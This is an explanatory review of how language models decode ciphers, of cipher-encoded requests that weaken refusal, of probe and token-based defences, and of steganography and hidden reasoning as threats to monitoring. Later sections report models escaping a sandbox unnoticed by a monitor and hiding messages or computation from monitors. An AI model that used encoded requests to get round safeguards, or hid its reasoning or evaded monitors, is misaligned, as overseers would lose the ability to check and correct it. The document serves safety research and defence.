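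Ciphertext may also be hard for a transcoder to represent. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They suggest the text was too unlike the transcoder's training data. Rare shifts would probably cause the same problem. Base64 might be easier, since it is common enough that even the one-layer model in Bricken and colleagues' study had features for it.

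The closest causal evidence on a cipher comes from path patching, not attribution graphs. In path patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) used this method to study sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. After 16 such examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the answer that continued the pattern 86% of the time.

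Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 to a small group of attention heads. In their account, the model first works out the ordinary sum, and heads at each example's answer detect that the answer differs from that sum. Six other heads then carry this difference to the new question and apply it. When the team replaced the output of those six heads with their output on ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

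They then tested Gemma on rot-2 encoding by giving it letters paired with the letters two places later, such as c → e and x → z, and asking it to continue. They replaced the output of the same six heads with the output those heads produced on a list that paired each letter with itself. Gemma's accuracy on the cipher fell substantially, and it copied the letter more often. It still got some answers right, so Ye and colleagues describe these heads as useful but not complete for the task.

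This is better evidence for a general shifting mechanism than the behavioural tests. If the model decoded rot-2 with a stored table, we wouldn't expect it to use the same heads for altered sums. The heads also play different roles depending on the size of the shift. On numbers, one head promoted the next number up, another promoted all larger digits, and a third contributed most when the shift was 2 or −2.

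However, the main cipher result covers only a small shift of single letters, which Gemma learned from examples. Gemma got no answers right when Gross and colleagues asked it to write whole words in rot-3, so having these heads was not enough to carry out a full cipher. Ye and colleagues also did not examine what the feed-forward networks contributed.

### When arithmetic looks like a lookup table

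Research on addition shows why it would be premature to conclude that a model decodes ROT13 with a stored table, even if someone traced a prompt and found a feature that looked like a table entry. Such a feature might be active only for "f with a shift of 13" and promote s.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features track the last digits. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes sums ending in 5. Other features track the approximate size of the answer, around 92. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 to 9 but kept the original tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

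The feature for 6 and 9 behaves like an entry in an addition table. But other studies of addition have found numbers arranged on circles or a helix, as in Llama's circular adder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into many features, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect lookup features. Before the threshold, a feature's score is a sum of contributions from its inputs. If x contributes g(x) and y contributes h(y), then

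[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both scores on the left are above its threshold. At least one score on the right must then be above the threshold too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the transcoder needs an intermediate step, which features for particular combinations provide.

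The same argument applies to a letter and a shift. In rot-3, v decodes to s, and in ROT13, f decodes to s. A feature that responded to both pairs would also have to respond to v in ROT13, which decodes to i, or to f in rot-3, which decodes to c. So a graph could contain features for particular letters and shifts even if the model did arithmetic. The risk of this mismatch is greater with Llama, because the constraint applies to the transcoder features but not to the neurons they replace, which multiply two readings of their input.

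Tracing many prompts would help, because each graph records a single calculation, and a graph of 36 + 59 doesn't show how the model adds other numbers. Ameisen and colleagues checked which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each feature, which led them to correct several of their labels. For example, they had taken the feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", because that was what usually followed it in ordinary text.

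A complete survey of shift ciphers would be much smaller, with 650 cases (26 letters times 25 shifts). It would show whether rot-12 and ROT13 use the same features. Shared features would make separate tables unlikely. Without them, the model might still be doing arithmetic that the transcoder had broken up, and researchers would need a test that doesn't depend on the transcoder, such as copying the result into an addition prompt.

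### How does the model find the right letter?

To decode "fgnl" as "stay", a model has to get the third letter from the n and not from the letters around it. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information came from the n, but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of Haiku repeating a name from earlier in a text. The graph shows that the name came from its earlier occurrence, but not how Haiku found it.

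In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. The attention score between two positions comes from multiplying their activations together through a fixed matrix W. If the activations at each position are a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = sum over i and j of (qᵢ × kⱼ × (feature i · W · feature j)) + bias and error terms

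Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the attending position, and kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the position it might attend to. The largest terms show which features attracted attention. For the repeated name, which belonged to an aunt, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the earlier name, Haiku stopped repeating it and guessed other names.

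The method also records which heads carried each influence. To make this manageable, it uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so influences that pass through the feed-forward networks are no longer linear. The method can explain why a head gave a position a high score, but it doesn't automatically show which competing positions mattered. Error nodes also still limit what it can explain. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found features for "correct answer" that attracted attention to the right option, but they could trace only part of how Haiku had identified that option.

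Attribution graphs of a model decoding ROT13 might show whether it finds the next ciphertext letter by its position in the word or by matching the ciphertext against the plaintext it has already written.

Another of their results suggests that a model could check a decoding without being able to produce it. When Haiku was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, certain heads detected that 23 fitted a sequence with steps of 5. There was no clear sign that Haiku calculated the sum and compared it with 23. A model might similarly detect that l and y are 13 places apart even if it couldn't turn l into y. That would give it the rough estimate of fit that McCoy and colleagues' Bayesian account requires.

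### How stable are the graphs?

An attribution graph predicts the effect of changing one feature, but the prediction assumes that the same features stay active afterwards. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on small Pythia models. The autoencoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each position, so features just below the cutoff can easily replace those just above it.

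Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair of autoencoders, the standard graph's prediction of the next layer's features was typically off by 74% of the true change. Li's alternative, which predicts the new scores and then selects the top features again, reduced the error to 12%.

These numbers don't apply directly to Anthropic's graphs, because Li didn't test cross-layer transcoders. The results also depend heavily on the selection rule. With a ReLU rule, which keeps every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, compared with 73% to 84% under TopK. Anthropic's JumpReLU rule doesn't fix the number of active features, but a feature's activation still jumps from zero when it crosses the threshold, so Anthropic's graphs could have a milder form of the same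 problem.

Predicting the features more accurately also didn't improve predictions of what the model would write. In Li's test on sentences where the model had to make the verb agree with the subject, the standard graph's average error was 0.146. The corrected version's was 0.285, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. A graph can therefore be wrong about which features switch on and still give a useful estimate of the effect on the output.

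Which features appear in a graph can also depend on chance. Li trained several sets of autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, then tried to express one set's graph using another set's features. The match scored 0.85 out of 1 with all of the second set's features, but 0.47 with only the active ones. Most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff. If cipher graphs behave the same way, two teams could trace the same ROT13 prompt in the same model and list noticeably different features for the step from f to s.

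## Why does readable decoding matter for safety?

Safety researchers need to know whether a model has understood a coded message and whether anyone watching it could tell. They often don't need to know exactly how the network turns f into s. They worry that people will write harmful requests in code to get past a model's safeguards, and that a model will hide its own reasoning, or a message to another model, from whoever is checking its output.

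### Requests written in code

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from examples in plain language, but they learn to read base64 and ROT13 from web text. Refusal training may therefore not cover everything a model can read, and a model might answer a coded request that it would have refused in plain English. Refusal can also depend on how early the model recognises what it is decoding. In the hidden-word case, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer before it had recognised the word it was spelling out.

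*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examined how coded prompts affect refusal inside three small open models. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a harmless one of the same form, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall that year. The typical difference between a model's activations on the two kinds of prompt gives a detection direction, and a prompt's score is how far its activations point in that direction. In Qwen3-8B, this detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. An attention head at layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, responds to the signal, and later heads strengthen the push towards refusal.

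In a pilot on Qwen3-8B, Frank encoded eight political prompts in three ways: a letter substitution that the model had to learn from examples, a substitution using Chinese characters, and base64. At the gate's layer, prompts in the letter code scored 5.1, lower than the harmless controls at 7.3. By layer 35 they scored 47.6, compared with 163.8 for the same prompts in plain text. The other two codes weakened the signal similarly. Frank doesn't make a general claim about base64, and eight prompts on one subject are too few to support one.

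The evidence for the letter substitution is better, because Frank also tested it on 120 prompts per model. The prompts were political for Qwen and harmful requests for the other two. The peak scores were:

| Model | Plain prompts | Coded prompts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

Swapping the gate's activations with those from a harmless prompt also had about 99% less effect on coded prompts than on plain ones in Phi and Gemma, and 70% less in Qwen. The models mostly treated the coded prompts as puzzles instead of refusing them.

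Frank then copied the gate's activation from the plain version of each prompt into the run on the coded version. In Phi, an automated check counted 58 refusals out of 120, up from none, which suggests that the missing signal was part of the reason Phi hadn't refused, though nobody checked those labels by hand. The same change had no effect in Qwen, but by that check Qwen had refused only nine of the 120 plain prompts, so there were few refusals to restore.

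In the Phi model, coded prompts scored about the same as harmless ones at the gate and scored higher only at layers 24 to 29. Perhaps the model works out the meaning too late for the gate to use it. That would fit the logit lens results, in which English words appeared only near the end of the network during decoding, though the words may form earlier than the lens shows. But the higher scores could also come from processing a code, whatever the message says, and Frank leaves the question open.

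These models may also have failed to decode many of the prompts. Qwen3-8B wrote most codes badly in Gross and colleagues' test, and a model that can't decode a request has no basis for refusing it. A better safety test would score each model only on the prompts it could decode correctly.

### Detecting coded requests

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A customer could teach a model a private code using training examples that look harmless individually, then send it harmful requests in that code. Screening the training data may miss this, so the defence uses a linear probe to check each prompt sent to the fine-tuned model. The probe turns a weighted sum of the activations at the prompt's last token into a score between 0 and 1, and the company sets the score at which a prompt is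 blocked.

The researchers built the probe for Llama 3.1 70B and had it read layer 32. They trained it on activations from eight fine-tuned copies of the model together, four with ordinary uses and four with codes, so that it couldn't rely on the quirks of any one copy. It detected nearly all the harmful prompts, including those in codes that its training had left out:

| Code | In the probe's training? | Harmful prompts detected |
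|---|---|---|
| Numbers in place of letters | Yes | 100% |
| Two shuffled alphabets | Yes | 100% |
| Words hidden in ordinary sentences | Yes | 100% |
| A third shuffled alphabet | No | 96.8% |
| Another way of hiding words in sentences | No | 99.3% |
| Letters looked up in a grid | No | 99.5% |

The probe was right at least 99.6% of the time on models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. A standard moderation filter caught almost none of the coded prompts. A Claude model told to reject any encoded text did very well on openly scrambled text but much worse on messages hidden in sentences.

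These results don't show that the probe can detect what an encoded prompt means. Every encoded prompt in the benchmark was harmful, because the researchers left out harmless uses of those models, so a probe that had learned only to recognise encoded text could have scored just as well. After training on plain text alone, the probe did poorly on encoded prompts, but it improved sharply once its training included a single type of encoding. The researchers conclude that it had learned to represent harm independently of the encoding, but the same improvement would occur if it had learned to treat any encoded text as harmful. Sending the models harmless questions in the same encodings would distinguish between these explanations. A company might be happy to block all encoded text from customers who have no reason to use it, but programmers have good reasons to paste base64 into chatbots.

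The weak results from plain-text training also affect how to interpret Frank's scores. Frank's detection direction came from plain prompts, so a coded prompt could score low on it while the model represented the harm in another direction. Many directions seem to carry information about harm. When the researchers removed the direction their probe used and trained a new probe on the rest, the new probe did almost as well, and they could repeat this about 100 times with little loss. If a model's own refusal depends mainly on the plain-text direction, an outside probe might catch a coded request that the model doesn't refuse.

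They did not test the probe against someone who knows about it and tries to evade it. They also report that the gap between a model's abilities in plain text and in encoded text shrinks as models get larger, so this problem should be greater for today's leading models than for the ones Frank studied.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that takes much less compute and doesn't use the model's internals. It measures the average number of characters per token, which is lower for ciphertext because ciphertext breaks into shorter tokens than ordinary text. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, and the rot-3 version into 294, or 2.1. The filter's threshold for that tokeniser is 2.92.

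The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain text and in five encoded forms: rot-3, base64, binary, leetspeak and reversed text. With the right threshold for each of four tokenisers, it separated plain from encoded prompts with more than 99% accuracy, even on texts only a few tokens long. The thresholds seem to have been set on the same prompts used to measure accuracy, so the figures may be slightly too high, but the two groups are so far apart that this probably matters little.

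Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the filter needs a second tokeniser to tell them from encoded text. A short encoded passage inside a long plain message barely changes the average number of characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time. Like the probe, the filter can't distinguish a harmful message in base64 from a harmless one. It also can't detect a message hidden in ordinary words, because these have a normal number of characters per token.

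### Why not decode everything first?

Ordinary software can decode base64 instantly, or try all 25 shifts of a shift cipher, and pass any readable result to the usual safety checks. This doesn't require understanding how the model works internally. It is the sensible first step for the simple codes used in most research on decoding, whether the code appears in a request or in a model's written reasoning.

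Even a private letter substitution gives limited protection. *ALICE* solved such ciphers without the key, and was nearly perfect on longer texts.

Decoding software can't reveal a message that uses normally spelled words with a privately agreed meaning. In the card-game study by Molinari and Bettineschi, two copies of a model agreed that certain innocent remarks would stand for the state of the deck. Decoding the letters of those remarks would not reveal that meaning. Text that reads like an ordinary answer also gives no reason to check it for a hidden message. Finally, the software can't recover reasoning that a model never writes down.

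For messages that look innocent, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, suggest looking at what a text does for its reader. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices there is one.) They compare a receiver, which knows the code, with a "sentinel" of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt some task with and without the text:

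value of the text to a reader = best score with it − best score without it

steganographic gap = value to the receiver − value to the sentinel

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel would each answer 40% of a set of questions correctly without the text. If reading it raises the receiver to 80% and the sentinel to 50%, the receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel gains 10. The gap is 30 points, so three-quarters of the text's usefulness to the receiver depends on knowing the code. If the sentinel can read ROT13, a message in ROT13 should produce almost no gap.

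This method doesn't require breaking the code or knowing what the model's normal text looks like, but a suitable sentinel is hard to find. The sentinel should be as capable as the suspected model but unable to read its code. A weaker model may also benefit less from reasoning that hides nothing. The result also depends on choosing a task for which the hidden information is useful.

### Can models hide their reasoning?

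Developers now commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI found in 2025 that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends investing in reasoning monitoring but warns that it may be fragile. Such monitoring would fail badly if a model could do its real reasoning in text that seemed to be about something else.

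Models can already hide a message they are given. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 34 models to hide a sequence of numbers in the first letters of their sentences while answering an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding 92% of the numbers correctly when the sequence had four digits in total and 79% when it had eight, but only 12% when it had fifty. When each number was a single digit, it hid every eight-digit sequence correctly. A monitor model noticed only about 1% of its messages made of single-digit numbers.

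Karpov then had five models use the hidden letters to work through arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while appearing to answer another question. Karpov chose problems that each model could solve with ordinary written steps but usually not without them. A success was a right answer that the monitor didn't notice, on a problem the model got wrong both when it answered at once and when it wrote 400 full stops first. The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and task, and zero for most. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops that it couldn't solve covertly, and there were no problems that it could solve only covertly.

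Prompting may not reveal everything a model could learn to do, so Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) also tried training in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. Their models had to track a changing value, such as a running total modulo 3, and record it at each step. In the hidden-message task, the prompt supplied the values and the model only had to hide them, for example in the formatting of an answer to a maths question. In the encoded-reasoning task, the model worked out the values itself and wrote them openly as meaningless words. In the hidden-reasoning task, it had to both work out the values and hide them.

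When given worked examples in the prompt, leading models could hide messages, but none used the formatting of its answer to reason covertly. They typically got the first few values right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models had already worked out those early values silently and were only writing them down, which is also a way of hiding a ready-made message.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training on hidden reasoning, it recorded 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

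Fine-tuning on correct examples worked better, but not for every model. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95% of the running totals correctly. For models that didn't reach 95%, it gives the length of the run and the final accuracy. Guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Hidden message | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
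| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 (39%) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 (52%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 (36%) |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. So models could learn to hide values and to calculate in a strange notation long before they could do both together. Schulz and colleagues suspect that doing both requires too much in one forward pass. The model must read back the last hidden value, calculate the next, encode it, and still write a sensible piece of the visible answer. They didn't test this explanation directly.

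One exception is a packing puzzle in which the model tried several ways of filling a bag with weighted items before choosing the best. Which combinations it tried first didn't affect the answer, so those choices could encode the hidden values. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could do this from a prompt. It got 92% of the final hidden answers right after 24 steps, compared with 46% when it wrote no working. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from guessing to perfect accuracy in about twenty training steps.

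Another result from the puzzle is more worrying because the training was closer to how companies train models. The researchers rewarded Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model, only for getting the final hidden answer right. By step 30 it had still learned to record the intermediate values covertly, though the prompt had described how to do so. When the researchers altered one hidden value partway through a text, models trained on the puzzle with reinforcement learning carried the error forward, so they seem to have been using the hidden values to calculate.

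An AI agent's working notes also contain many choices that hardly matter, such as variable names in a program, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these. Their results are reassuring for most other text. A major limitation is that they tested the leading models only with prompts and trained only smaller ones, so they can't rule out that the same training would work on a frontier model.

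### Reading a code and thinking in it

A model translating a ROT13 message is given all the ciphertext and can answer in plain English. To reason in ROT13, it must write each intermediate result as ciphertext, which is usually harder for models than reading it. It then has to decode what it wrote before it can take the next step, and an early mistake can make every later step wrong. This helps explain why models in *All Code, No Thought* could often translate a cipher that they couldn't reason in.

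Training can narrow the difference. Fang and Marks fine-tuned a model to reason in ROT13, and the models that Schulz and colleagues trained learned encoded reasoning very quickly. But the notation those models used only had to represent a few values, which is much easier than writing a mathematical argument in cipher.

A model has to compute in a code to hide its reasoning there, but it only has to read the code to act on a harmful request. A model that scores poorly at reasoning in cipher may therefore still act on harmful requests written in one.

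### What could internal readouts add?

If a model reasoned in a code that no program could undo, its activations might still reveal what it was thinking about. Fang and Marks recovered much of their model's ROT13 reasoning from its activations, but a code that arose during training might not match English word for word. It might use one odd word to represent a whole idea, or the layout of a list to represent a number.

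The packing puzzle would make a good intermediate test. The experimenter knows its hidden values, but no letters spell them out. A researcher could train a probe or apply a lens to the Qwen model while it writes each packing, to see whether the current value appears. Changing that value inside the network should change the packings that follow.

The stronger argument for internal readouts is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything, in plain text or in code. In AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition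 student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the main stage of learning from text. If that continues, each stronger base model will rely less on written reasoning.

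Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor substitute for reading what it writes. AISI also had models try to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor checked what they did but not what they wrote. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

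Models have also gained control over the reasoning they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring, but GPT-6 Astra has since shown much more control. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change its reasoning in 1.7% of tests on medium-length reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. A model with this much control doesn't need a cipher to hide incriminating reasoning, because it can leave that part out. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with more controllable reasoning did this unprompted, completing side tasks that its reasoning didn't mention.

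Readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or published the number of records. The result may not apply to other pairs of models. AISI points out that models from one family may share blind spots, and other studies have found cases where the reasoning helped.

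This decline isn't inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that, on three benchmarks, made models' behaviour easier to predict from both their written reasoning and probes on their activations. The method doesn't use feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. But the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that written reasoning will probably never again be as easy to monitor as it is now.

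OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations, and Anthropic already does it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that tools for turning activations into text form the basis of some of the company's production monitors. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found invented details in such descriptions, which may explain why. These mistakes are easier to tolerate in a monitor that only flags suspicious conversations for a person to check than in one that automatically blocks an agent's actions.
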